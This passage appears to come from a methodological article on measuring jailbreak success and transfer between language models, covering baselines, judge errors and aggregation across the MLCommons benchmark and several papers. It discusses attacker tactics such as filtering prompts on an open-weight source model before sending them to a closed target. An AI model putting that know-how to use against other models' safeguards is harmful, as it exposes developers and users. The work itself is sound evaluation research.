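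The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the full log has 400 attack prompts and only 100 plain requests, so each baseline outcome appears in four pairs. Entering all 400 pairs would overstate the evidence. Testers can instead run the test separately for each type of attack, with one prompt per behavior.

### Counting only refused behaviors

The refused-only rate comes closest to the usual meaning of a jailbreak, because it covers only cases with a refusal to get past. Losses don't affect it, and it can reach 100% whatever the target's baseline compliance.

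The main weakness of the refused-only rate is that a target may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose a target has a 20% chance of answering any plain request, and the attack has no effect. In a baseline run of 100 behaviors, we would expect 20 answers and 80 refusals. With the attack, the target would answer about 16 of the 80 it had refused, so the refused-only rate would be 20%. The target would also refuse about 16 of the 20 it had answered. Uplift is zero because the two changes cancel, but the refused-only rate counts the 16 gains as successes of the attack.

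The problem grows with the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues measured a baseline of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B with one attempt and 0.83 with 50. If testers had used a single attempt to identify the refused requests, then run an "attack" that only repeated each request unchanged up to 50 times, the refused-only rate would have been very roughly (0.83 − 0.31)/0.69, or 75%.

Testers can check whether the target would have answered the refused requests anyway by sending them again without the attack, with as many attempts as the attack gets. If the target answers 10 of 80 refused requests this way and 15 under attack, the attack accounts for about 5 of the 15.

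Comparing targets is also difficult because each target refuses a different set of behaviors. X refuses 60 of 100 and Y refuses 98. Even a permissive model refuses the 60, so they may be harder to break than the average behavior in Y's set. Using only the behaviors that both targets refuse makes the sets equal, but the result then doesn't cover the rest.

### Dividing uplift by the refusal rate

Rescaled uplift has the same form as a correction that toxicologists have used for a century. Some insects in a poison test would have died anyway, and a control group that gets no poison shows how many. If a share C would die without the poison, and the poison kills a share P of the others, total mortality is C + P(1 − C). Solving for P gives

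P = (total mortality − C) / (1 − C).

This is *Abbott's formula*, named after W. S. Abbott, who used it in 1925. It gives rescaled uplift when baseline compliance replaces C and the raw transfer rate replaces total mortality.

The formula assumes that the poison never saves an insect that would have died. The matching assumption for jailbreaks is that an attack never turns compliance into refusal. Without such losses, rescaled uplift equals the refused-only rate. In the table above, the 3 losses account for the difference between 15% and 18.75%. Because an attack can cause refusals, a negative rescaled uplift can be a real effect, whereas a negative corrected mortality can only be noise or a flaw in the experiment.

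Toxicologists also need the formula because their treated and control insects are different animals, so they can't tell which treated insects would have died anyway. Jailbreak testers don't have this problem, because they use the same behaviors in both runs and can count gains and losses directly. Rescaled uplift is therefore most useful to readers who have only the two overall percentages.

Toxicologists apply the correction only at some levels of control mortality. *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation*, a study of poisoned bait for mosquitoes, used Abbott's formula when 5 to 20% of the control mosquitoes died, and rejected and repeated the trial when more than 20% died. Jailbreak testers have no such convention, and some of the baselines they correct for are much higher than 20%.

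A high baseline makes the result sensitive to small errors because the formula divides by a small number. The best attack that Chu and colleagues tested on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 0.88 of requests. With the single-attempt baseline of 0.31, its rescaled uplift is 0.57/0.69, or 83%. With the 50-attempt baseline of 0.83, the uplift is 0.05/0.17, or 29%. Raising that baseline by three points, to 0.86, would roughly halve the uplift to 0.02/0.14, or 14%.

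### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

The largest published use of the subtraction is the first MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a draft from October 2025. Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 plain requests in 12 hazard categories to 39 open-weight text models. They also applied every attack tactic in their collection to every request. The same judge labeled both sets of responses, marking each response *violating* if it was hazardous and *non-violating* if it was not.

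MLCommons's main figure, the *Resilience Gap*, is the non-violating rate on plain requests minus the non-violating rate under attack. In its example, a model's non-violating rate falls from 80% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Because the violating rate is 100% minus the non-violating rate, it rises by the same amount, from 20% to 40%, so the gap equals uplift.

Across the 39 models, the average non-violating rate fell 19.8 points, from 79.89% to 60.07%. MLCommons describes this as a reduction of 19.81%, which readers could mistake for a relative change. The relative fall is 19.8/79.89, or 24.8%, which is also the rescaled uplift.

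All 39 models had a lower non-violating rate under attack, and 35 also received a lower grade. The grades are a poor measure of the gap because they depend on fixed bands. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the "Good" band runs from 7.7% to 23.1% violating responses, so a model could go from 8% to 23% and keep its grade, or from 22% to 24% and lose it.

The table below shows how much the choice of figure matters for six hazards. It converts their published non-violating rates to violating rates and adds the rescaled uplift.

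| Hazard | Violating, plain requests | Violating, under attack | Uplift (points) | Rescaled uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 40.7% | 47.1% | 6.4 | 10.8% |
| Violent crimes | 24.8% | 44.2% | 19.3 | 25.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20.1% | 43.6% | 23.5 | 29.4% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1% | 41.3% | 15.3 | 20.6% |
| Hate | 11.1% | 36.8% | 25.7 | 28.9% |
| Intellectual property | 11.9% | 34.1% | 22.3 | 25.3% |
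| All 12 hazards | 20.1% | 39.9% | 19.8 | 24.8% |

Sexual content has the highest violating rate under attack of all 12 hazards and also the smallest uplift. The models already gave violating responses to 41% of the plain requests for sexual content, but a reader who saw only the Resilience Gap might think they protect best against it. Hate has the largest uplift but only the ninth-highest violating rate under attack. Indiscriminate weapons has the largest rescaled uplift, so each of the three figures puts a different hazard first.

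The poor baseline left fewer refusals to break, which explains only part of the small uplift for sexual content. If the attacks had removed the same share of non-violating responses in this category as they did overall, the uplift would have been about 14.7 points. Losses could account for the rest. For example, if the attacks broke a quarter of the refusals and turned a fifth of the violating responses into non-violating ones, the uplift would be 6.7 points, close to the observed 6.4. The remaining refusals in this category may also have been harder to break.

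A count of movement in both directions would help to separate these explanations. Goel and colleagues define one: for each tactic, and for all tactics together, the number of responses that change from non-violating to violating and the number that change the other way. Their published results give only the net changes. Even these contain signs of losses. For every tactic but one, at least one model gave more non-violating responses under attack than it had to the plain requests. (The text has "fewer" at this point, but the positive values in the accompanying chart mean more.)

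Goel and colleagues suggest that a lot of movement in both directions would indicate that a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attacks are largely independent. Chance could also cause this movement, because a model that answers at random produces gains and losses even when the attack does nothing. Running the plain requests a second time would show how much movement to expect without an attack.

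The average gap also depends on which tactics are included. All but one tactic lowered at least one model's non-violating rate by more than 30 points, but the least effective had a negligible effect overall. Since every tactic has equal weight, adding weak ones would shrink the Resilience Gap without making any model safer. The gap in the 2026 version of the benchmark was 7.6 points, but that version used different models and requests, so the smaller figure isn't evidence of progress.

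### When judge errors cancel

All of these calculations take the judge's verdicts as correct. With an imperfect judge, the measured rate also depends on TPR and FPR, the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the judge flags as harmful. As in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), we can write the relationship as a straight line:

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

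If TPR and FPR are the same in the baseline run and the attack run, the first term is the same in both and disappears when we subtract:

measured uplift = (TPR − FPR) × true uplift.

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% scores the full invented log, where the baseline is 20% and the raw rate is 32.5%. It would measure 26% and 36%, for an uplift of 10 points instead of 12.5. False alarms raise both rates but add nothing to the difference, and the judge's errors multiply it by 0.8. Ranking attacks or targets by uplift would still give the correct order, as long as the same TPR and FPR applied to all of them.

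The cancellation fails when the judge's error rates differ between the runs. Suppose an attack has no effect, and the true rate of harmful responses is 20% with or without it. The judge catches 83% of harmful responses in both runs, but wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses to plain requests and 30% of harmless responses to attack prompts. The measured rates are then 24.6% without the attack and 40.6% with it. The attack appears to add 16 points, but the whole difference comes from the higher false alarm rate on attack prompts.

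Error rates could plausibly differ like this. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks that confuse the target may make it produce invented or off-topic material, which common judges tend to flag as harmful. The judge's accuracy can also depend on the target. Claude 2.1, for instance, had a safe way of responding that two judges often mistook for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

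*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models to plain requests and four kinds of attack. A StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of the responses as harmful, but people rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. The study then scored four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

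Those accuracies are probably lower than the judges would achieve on ordinary responses, because another judge had already flagged every response in the set as harmful. The set can't be used to measure how many harmful responses judges miss, since people labeled only flagged ones. But it does show that false alarms vary with the attack and the target. On Gemma 3 1B, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest measured success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful.

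MLCommons published enough about its 2025 judge to check whether the judge's errors could have cancelled. Goel and colleagues estimated its error rates on a set built by applying all of their attack tactics to 921 items. The judge labeled 29.7% of non-violating responses as violating (its FPR) and 17.1% of violating responses as non-violating, so its TPR was 82.9%. TPR − FPR is 0.532, the highest of the five judges they tried.

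These error rates can't apply to the baseline run. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of non-violating responses would flag at least 29.7% of responses even from a perfectly safe model, and the measured baseline was 20.1%. The measured gap of 19.8 points would correspond to a true uplift of 19.8/0.532, or 37 points, only if the error rates applied to both runs.

The usual correction makes the contradiction explicit. *Rogan–Gladen* estimation, in the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses, solves the straight-line equation for the true rate:

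true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the attack run, this gives (0.399 − 0.297)/0.532, or about 19%. For the baseline run, it gives (0.201 − 0.297)/0.532, an impossible −18%, so the judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on responses to plain requests. Three of the 39 models earned "Very Good" on the plain requests, meaning at most 7.7% violating responses. For those models, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than 7.7% of harmless responses, unless it flagged harmless responses more readily than harmful ones.

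The true gap then depends on how often the judge wrongly flags non-violating responses to plain requests, which the attack-derived set doesn't cover. Assuming a true rate under attack of 19% and a TPR of 82.9%, an error rate of 20% on those responses would put the true baseline close to zero and the true uplift at about 19 points. At 10%, the baseline would be about 14% and the uplift about 5 points. At 5%, there would be no uplift. The 19% is also uncertain, since a one-point error in the 29.7% would move it by about 1.5 points.

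Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than they would accept in a finished benchmark, but argue that it is stable enough for grading. That argument would work if the judge's errors were the same across models and across the two runs, but the baseline figure shows that they differ between the runs. The Resilience Gap is still good evidence of how this judge's verdicts change under attack, but weak evidence of how many more harmful responses the attacks produced.

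Another problem with the refused-only rate is that false alarms don't cancel, even when the judge's error rates are constant. Suppose a target always answers 20 of 100 behaviors and always refuses the rest, with or without a useless attack. A judge with a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and independent errors in each run would label about 74 behaviors as refused in the baseline run. In the attack run, it would label about 9 of those 74 as successes. The refused-only rate would be 12%, while the expected uplift would be zero.

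Testers can reduce all of these errors by having people label a random sample of responses from each run, including those the judge counted as refusals. They can then estimate TPR and FPR separately for each run and apply the correction above. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small. Testers who reuse one set of error rates for several models assume that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them.

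Another method in that paper avoids the division. In its simplest form, testers take the share of the labeled sample that people found harmful, add the share of the whole run that the judge flags, and subtract the share of the sample that it flags. Suppose people find 30% of the attack sample harmful, and the judge flags 42% of the sample and 40% of the whole run. The corrected rate is 30 + 40 − 42 = 28%. If the corresponding baseline figures are 8%, 14% and 15%, the corrected baseline is 8 + 15 − 14 = 9%. The uplift is 19 points, compared with 25 from the judge's verdicts alone.

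## Deciding whether the attack must first work on the source model

The corrections for baseline compliance all concern the target model. Testers must also decide how to treat attack prompts that failed on the source model. In the invented log, 200 of the 400 attack prompts failed there, and 34 of those 200 still worked on the target. Four common figures differ in how testers treat these prompts.

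| Figure | Calculation | Result | Where it counts prompts that failed on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transfer rate | 130/400 | 32.5% | In the numerator and the denominator |
| Joint rate | 96/400 | 24% | In the denominator only |
| Conditional transfer rate | 96/200 | 48% | Nowhere |
| Transfer ratio (target success divided by source success) | 130/200 | 65% | In the numerator only |

The transfer ratio doesn't depend on whether the same prompts succeed on both models. If all 130 successes on the target had come from prompts that failed on the source, the ratio would still be 65%, but the conditional rate would be zero. The conditional rate cannot exceed the ratio, because the joint successes are a subset of the target's successes.

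### Attackers, defenders and scientists

The conditional rate suits an attacker who can test prompts on the source first. If the attacker sends the target only the 200 prompts that worked on the source, 96 succeed. If the attacker sends all 400, 130 succeed. Filtering keeps 74% of the successes and halves the number of attempts on the target. Fewer attempts can matter a lot because people who develop attacks directly on a closed model risk a ban, as Angell (2026) noted in a talk about the study of 20 models. He also said that AI companies had emailed jailbreak researchers he knows to ask what they were doing.

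The conditional rate leaves out the effort of finding prompts that work on the source model. A conditional rate of 48% means that about half of those prompts also work on the target, whether half of all prompts work on the source or only one in a hundred. The joint rate includes that effort, so a joint rate of 24% means the attacker has to make about four prompts for each one that works on both models.

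The raw rate is still the right measure of a company's exposure to a published set of attack prompts, because a company that defended against only the 96 prompts that worked on both models would remain vulnerable to 34 others. If the company expects attackers to filter their prompts on a particular open-weight model, the conditional rate for that source better predicts what share of incoming attempts will succeed.

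None of the four figures is enough on its own to determine whether two models share a weakness. A conditional rate of 48% would be strong evidence of a link if prompts that failed on the source almost never worked on the target, but no evidence if those prompts also worked 48% of the time.

### Where the condition came from

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers. In that field, an *adversarial example* is usually an image with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. An image must therefore fool the source to count as an adversarial example, so the share of adversarial examples that also fool a second classifier is a conditional rate, even if it isn't labeled as one. But some people call any deliberately altered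 image adversarial, whether or not it fooled the source. Under that usage, the share of adversarial examples that fool a second classifier is a raw rate.

Requiring an attack to work on the source model first is especially useful when an experiment finds no transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that act on the internal representations of image classifiers and language models instead of their inputs. These attacks succeeded on the models they were made for and failed on others. Without the successes on the source models, the failures could have meant that the attacks didn't work on any model.

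Early jailbreak research also required the attack to work on the source model first. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, an automated attack that writes its prompts in ordinary language. The paper's transfer test took only the prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4 or Vicuna and tried them on other models. It compared them with successful prompts from GCG, an older automated attack that adds a nonsense string to the request. PAIR's Vicuna prompts transferred more readily than GCG's to every model tested except GPT-3.5.

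These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and, according to Angell, GCG no longer works well on most current ones. But the method of comparison still causes problems. Suppose attack P succeeds on the source for 90 of 100 behaviors, and 45 of its prompts also work on the target. Attack Q succeeds on the source for 20, and 14 of its prompts also work on the target. Q has the higher conditional rate, 70% against 50%, but P breaks the target on more than three times as many behaviors. Q may have succeeded only on the easiest behaviors. To compare the attacks fairly, testers can report joint rates over all 100 behaviors, or conditional rates over only the behaviors that both attacks broke on the source.

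*Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduces TAP, compares it with the earlier method PAIR, and covers transferability in an appendix. Any transfer comparison between the two methods has the same problem unless both sets of prompts went through the same filter and covered the same behaviors.

The conditional rate also depends on when the attacker stops tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes limited transfer to attack text that overfits the source model's parameters. More tuning can therefore add prompts that work only on the source. For example, a short run might produce 100 prompts that work on the source, 60 of which transfer, and a longer run might produce 200, 96 of which transfer. The conditional rate then falls from 60% to 48%, even though 36 more prompts work on the target.

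A prompt can also pass the source filter without overcoming a refusal, if the source would have answered the plain request. Vicuna, which PAIR used as a source, answers some harmful requests when asked plainly. Testers who use the conditional rate therefore need a baseline run on the source as well as the target. In their cross-model comparison, Ball and colleagues dropped attacks made for requests that the source already answered.

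### How source success favors easy behaviors

Selecting on source success gives easy behaviors more weight, as the original log showed. If those behaviors are also easy on the target, the conditional rate will be high even when the source result provides no other information about the target.

A more extreme invented log has the same two groups of behaviors, but within each group, prompts that worked on the source model succeed on the target no more often than prompts that failed on the source.

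| | Group A (target complies when asked plainly) | Group B (target refuses when asked plainly) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Prompts that succeed on the source | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Of these, prompts that also succeed on the target | 54 (90%) | 2 (5%) | 56 (56%) |
| Prompts that fail on the source | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Of these, prompts that succeed on the target | 18 (90%) | 14 (5%) | 32 (11%) |

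The conditional rate is 56%, higher than the 48% in the original log, and prompts that worked on the source are five times as likely to work on the target as those that failed. Both differences are due entirely to group A, which supplies 20% of the prompts but 60% of the source successes. Once we know which group a behavior belongs to, the source result doesn't help us predict the target result.

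Two models can comply with the same requests for reasons unrelated to the attack. For example, if both answer questions about dating apps because neither developer forbids it, attack prompts for those questions will "transfer" almost every time.

### Comparing prompts that worked with prompts that failed

To look for a weakness that the source and target models share, testers should first compare how the target responds to prompts that worked on the source and to prompts that failed there. They should then repeat the comparison using only behaviors that the target refuses when asked plainly.

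| | Worked on the source | Failed on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original log, all behaviors | 96/200 = 48% | 34/200 = 17% |
| Original log, refused behaviors | 42/140 = 30% | 18/180 = 10% |
| Second log, all behaviors | 56/100 = 56% | 32/300 = 11% |
| Second log, refused behaviors | 2/40 = 5% | 14/280 = 5% |

The link remains only in the original log. A conditional rate restricted to refused behaviors, like the 30% here, should still be reported alongside the 10%.

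Testers can also estimate how much of the link comes from the mix of behaviors. If results on the two models were unrelated across the whole original log, we would expect 200 × 130/400 = 65 joint successes. If they were unrelated within each group, we would expect 60 × 70/80 in group A and 140 × 60/320 in group B, or about 79 in total. The log has 96, which is 31 more than 65. The mix of groups accounts for about 14 of those 31, leaving about 17.

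Differences between behaviors could still explain those 17, because group B may also contain easier and harder behaviors. To check, testers can treat every behavior as its own group. For each one, they multiply the number of prompts that worked on the source by the number that worked on the target, then divide by the number of prompts for that behavior. The sum across behaviors is the number of joint successes expected if the link came only from differences between behaviors. If the actual count is larger, testers can check whether chance could explain it by shuffling the source results within each behavior a few thousand times and counting how often the shuffled log has at least as many joint successes as the real one.

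This test needs several prompts per behavior. It can only use behaviors for which some prompts work on the source model and others fail, because otherwise shuffling changes nothing.

Some attack prompts also work on almost any model, which can link success on the source to success on the target even within a single behavior. Whether this link counts as a shared weakness depends on the question. Two models that both fail against role-play attacks do share a weakness, but every other model may have it too. To find out whether the two have something particular in common, a researcher could repeat the test within each style of attack, or check whether an unrelated source model predicts the target's failures equally well.

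Ball and colleagues' results suggest that differences between requests and between attacks are large enough to matter. On each of four models, they studied whether an attack made for one request also worked on others. The similarity of the two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. When they also accounted for how easy each request was and how strong each attack was, their statistical model explained 61–79%. These tests did not measure transfer between models, but differences in ease of this size could produce a high conditional rate there too.

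### AUROC, and why the share of successes doesn't move it

The comparison of 48% with 17% treats the source result as pass or fail. If testers have a graded score for each prompt, such as an average over several responses, they lose information by splitting the scores at one threshold. They can instead compute *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which takes every possible threshold into account.

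To draw the curve, testers set a threshold on the source score, then calculate the share of prompts that work on the target and the share of prompts that fail on the target that score above it. Each threshold gives one point, with the share of failures on the horizontal axis and the share of successes on the vertical. Lowering the threshold traces the curve from the bottom left to the top right. If the source scores carry no information about success on the target, both shares rise at the same rate, the curve follows the diagonal, and the area under it is 0.5. If every prompt that works on the target outscores every prompt that fails there, the area is 1. This area is the statistic described earlier, the chance that a random success on the target has a higher source score than a random failure.

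The original log records only pass or fail on the source, so the curve has one point between the corners. The source pass rate was 73.8% (96 of 130) for prompts that worked on the target and 38.5% (104 of 270) for prompts that failed on it. The area under the curve is (0.738 + 1 − 0.385)/2, or 0.68.

The AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of prompts that work on the target, because each share has its own denominator. Suppose the testers add 270 prompts that all fail on the target and have the same source results as the 270 existing failures. The number of failures doubles, but 38.5% of them still passed on the source, so the AUROC stays the same while the rates fall. The AUROC would change if the added prompts all failed on both models.

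| | Raw transfer rate | Conditional transfer rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 32.5% | 48% | 0.68 |
| With 270 added prompts that fail on the target, 104 of which work on the source | 19.4% | 31.6% | 0.68 |
| With 270 added prompts that fail on both models | 19.4% | 48% | 0.77 |

AUROC therefore lets researchers compare pairs of models even when some targets are much easier to break than others. But as the last row shows, padding a test set with prompts that work on neither model makes the source look like a better predictor, because those prompts are easy to classify. AUROC also doesn't measure exposure, since it can be 0.9 whether 2% or 60% of the prompts work on the target.

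It also does not remove the effect of easy behaviors. The second invented log has an AUROC of 0.75 over all prompts but 0.5 within each group. In the original log, restricting the calculation to refused behaviors lowers the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.66.

### AUROC across 20 models

Angell and colleagues used AUROC in their study of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their attack prompts combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests. Each model responded to each prompt ten times, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 1.

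They average a prompt's ten scores on the source model, so the result is high only if the prompt works reliably. On the target model, they take the maximum of the ten scores and count a success if it reaches 0.5, because an attacker needs only one harmful response. The AUROC then measures how well reliability on the source predicts at least one success in ten on the target.

They compared this with how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly to it, then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. Pairs with high overlap never had a low AUROC, though some pairs with low overlap had a high one. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

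That pattern is good evidence that similar models tend to fail on the same prompts, but the number of comparisons is smaller than it appears. Angell and colleagues plot 380 pairs, counting each pair once in each direction. They average the AUROC over both directions, and their similarity measure is symmetric, so there are only 190 distinct values. Six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, which leaves 15 distinct pairs for the tighter relationship. The pairs also reuse the same few models, so they aren't independent.

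The AUROC values may be high partly because many of the prompts fail on every model. Angell said in his talk that success rates were "actually pretty low". An analysis within each request and strategy would show how much of the AUROC comes from easy requests and weak strategies.

Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment meant to go beyond correlation. They trained a source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests, which made the two models' representations more similar. They then measured transfer with a graded form of the conditional rate, averaging the target's maximum scores over all prompts whose mean score on the source reached a threshold. This average rose as training went on. In the first version of the paper, they write that the increased similarity "causally improves" transfer and makes prompts more effective on the target.

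Training changed only the source model, not the 10,329 prompts or the target. The rate rose because a different selection of prompts passed the threshold, and no prompt became more effective against the target. In the original log, suppose 40 prompts that fail on the target no longer work on the retrained source. The conditional rate rises from 96/200 (48%) to 96/160 (60%), while the raw rate stays at 32.5%.

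Angell described a case like this in his talk. A well-known role-play prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers and some of its own refusals, it mostly resisted the prompt too. Such prompts drop out of the denominator, which raises the conditional rate. An attacker still benefits because the retrained source is a better filter for choosing what to send to the target.

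Another part of the experiment used new attacks optimized against the source before and after the training. Here the prompts did change, and they may have become more effective on the target. But Angell explained that not all of these attacks worked on the source, so the researchers again kept only those above certain strengths. Comparing the raw rate over all the optimized prompts before and after training would distinguish the effect of better attacks from the effect of better selection.

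The revised version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), has a more cautious abstract, in which increasing similarity "systematically increases" transfer. The paper also reports that prompts giving the model a persona transfer far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. Angell, Brinkmann and He suggest that ordinary language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of a single model. Another possible reason is that some models can't read the cipher. In his talk, Angell described a model that misunderstood a garbled request and supplied harmless information instead.

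### When transfer is better in one direction

For a fixed set of prompts, the joint rate is the same whichever model we call the source, but the conditional rate usually changes. In the original log, 48% of the prompts that work on the source also work on the target, while 74% (96 of 130) of those that work on the target also work on the source. The numerator is 96 in both cases, so the rates differ only because a different number of prompts break each model. We can't tell from such an asymmetry whether the models' weaknesses differ.

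An asymmetry in transfer between two models can be more informative if testers make separate prompts on each model. Ball and colleagues did this by running GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on each of four models, which gave 10,000 attack strings per model. Strings made on Llama 3.2 1B, which they describe as better aligned than Qwen 2.5 3B, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama. The revised version of their paper, published in a journal in June 2026, reports this comparison only for requests that the target refuses without an attack, so the target's baseline compliance can't explain the difference.

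Strings made on Llama may transfer to Qwen more often than the reverse because attacks made on a tougher model are stronger. Qwen was also much easier than Llama to break with attacks made on itself, so most strings may work on Qwen, whatever their source. To tell these explanations apart, testers could compare Llama's strings with Qwen's own on the same Qwen requests. If Llama's do better, the source helped. If both do equally well, Qwen's general weakness is enough to explain the asymmetry. Transfer from Qwen to Llama produced so few successes that Ball and colleagues found no statistically significant predictors of which strings would transfer.

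They also found strings that failed on the request they were made for but worked on other requests to the same model. A tester who discards every string that fails its first trial would miss these. Success on the source request is therefore a poor test of whether to keep an attack, at least for attacks that can be attached to any request. The finding concerns reuse within one model, but the same rule would also discard the 34 prompts in the original log that fail on the source model and work on the target model.

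### Few successes on a robust source

The conditional rate is least reliable when the source is hard to break, because only a few prompts enter the denominator. In one test by Ball and colleagues, the standard attack succeeded on Llama 3.2 in 29 of 2,000 combinations of string and request. If 10 of those 29 were to work on another model, the conditional rate would be 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 53%. This interval is too narrow if several of the 29 share a string or a request, because their results would then tend to be correlated. If the source resists every prompt, the conditional rate is undefined, though the raw rate can still be high.

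Averaging transfer rates over several sources can hide small denominators. If 3 of 4 successes transfer from a robust source and 60 of 200 from a weak one, the average of the two rates is 52.5%, while pooling the prompts gives 63/204, or 31%. The two differ because the average gives the four prompts as much weight as the 200. Studies that drop sources with no successes also leave out the most robust models, and readers can't tell this from the rate. Publishing the number of successes on each source and the number that transferred lets readers see both effects.

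Judge errors also do more damage here. Suppose 4 of 400 prompts truly succeed on a robust source, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 396 responses, or about 20. Then about five in six of the flagged successes are errors, and the conditional rate mostly describes prompts that never worked on the source. With only about 24 flagged successes, people can read them all.

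### Replaying prompts on the source

Some prompts pass the source filter by luck. In the first version of their paper, Angell and colleagues plotted the gap between the highest and lowest of each prompt's ten scores. Most prompts had no gap, but nearly one in five had the maximum gap, with at least one response scoring 0 and another scoring 1. A tester who sampled only one response to such a prompt could have recorded either result.

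Testers can measure the effect by sending the successful prompts to the source again. Suppose that, of the 400 prompts in the original log, 150 always work on the source, 100 work half the time and 150 never work. The first run would give about 200 successes, as in the log, made up of the 150 reliable prompts and 50 that work half the time. In a replay of those 200, all the reliable prompts would work again, but only about 25 of the other 50 would. The *replay rate*, the share of successful prompts that work again, would be about 175/200, or 87.5%.

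If the target were an exact copy of the source, its expected conditional rate would also be 87.5%. The original log's 48% should therefore be compared with 87.5% rather than 100%, so the target reproduces about 55% of what a copy would. This comparison works only if the replay and the target run use the same number of attempts per prompt. Chang and colleagues applied the same principle when they used half of the source's responses to choose prompts and the other half to score the source.

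Luck matters more when an attack method tries many candidates and stops at the first one the judge passes. Every saved prompt has then succeeded at least once, but some may rarely succeed again. Replaying the prompts also helps catch random judge errors, though not errors the judge repeats every time.

Some papers publish a grid of success rates by source and target model. In *GUARD* (2025), the grid's diagonal shows "self-transfer", meaning success on the model the prompts were made for. Such a diagonal gives replay rates if the testers kept only successful prompts and sent them to the source again. If it reuses verdicts from the search, it gives the search's success rate, and readers can't tell from it how many of those successes were luck.

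## Counting by prompt or by behavior

After choosing which attack prompts to count, testers still have to combine the results into one figure. They can weight every prompt or every behavior equally, and they can average the results or look for the best one. The two weightings give the same average when every behavior has the same number of prompts. Keeping only the prompts that worked on the source model usually leaves some behaviors with more prompts than others.

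### Four ways to combine the same results

Write n for the number of prompts a behavior has and s for the number of those that succeed on the target.

- The *pooled rate* adds up s over all behaviors and divides by the sum of n. The raw, joint and conditional rates worked out from the invented log are all pooled.
- The *behavior-averaged rate* is the mean of s/n over behaviors.
- The *any-prompt rate* is the share of behaviors with s of at least 1.
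- The *best-template rate* applies to attacks that use *templates*, fixed texts that can hold any request. Testers try each template on every behavior, work out the share of behaviors it breaks, and report the highest share.

Suppose the four prompts per behavior in the invented log came from four templates, which succeed on the target for 41, 35, 30 and 24 of the 100 behaviors. The best-template rate is then 41%, between the pooled rate of 32.5% and the any-prompt rate of 44%. It always lies between those two when each template is tried once on every behavior. An attacker who knows the best template gets answers for 41 behaviors with 100 prompts, and trying the other three templates as well adds only three more behaviors.

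The best-template rate is too high if testers pick the template using the same results they report. If ten templates each have a true success rate of 20% and their results are independent, the highest observed rate on 100 behaviors will be about 26%. In a transfer test, testers can easily avoid this by choosing the template on the source model and reporting its rate on the target. But that template may not be the most effective one on the target. Chang and colleagues found that the best of 91 templates on one small model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data in separate runs. Some of these differences probably reflect near-ties, since the top template changed in a third of pairs even between near-copies.

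### Two meanings of "Top-1"

Papers rarely use these names. In an appendix, Chouldechova and colleagues list six quantities that jailbreak papers call an attack success rate.

| Their name | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One-shot | The chance that a single response to a request succeeds |
| Top 1 of K | The chance that at least one of K responses to the same request succeeds |
| Top 1 of T (transfer) | The chance that at least one of a set of modifications, made on other data, succeeds for a request |
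| Top 1 of Φ | The chance that at least one of a set of sampling settings gives a success for a request |
| Best 1 from T (transfer, universal) | The success rate of the best single modification, from a set made on other data, over new requests |
| Best 1 from T (in-sample, universal) | The success rate of the best single modification over the same requests used to make the set |

The third row is the any-prompt rate, and the last two are best-template rates. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the any-prompt rate, where a different attempt can succeed on each request. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses the same term for the success rate of the single best template. On the invented log, "Top-1" could therefore mean 44% or 41%. The gap would be far wider if each of the four templates broke a different 25 behaviors, because the any-prompt rate would be 100% and the best-template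 rate 25%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that "attack success rate" is a misleading name, because these rates give the share of *goals* an attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work. That is true of all six rows in the table, but some published rates do divide by the number of attacks. The table has no row for a rate that pools all prompts when some behaviors have more prompts than others. To include one, we would have to change the distribution of requests so that a behavior with 90 prompts comes up 45 times as often as one with two.

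### How filtering on the source creates unequal weights

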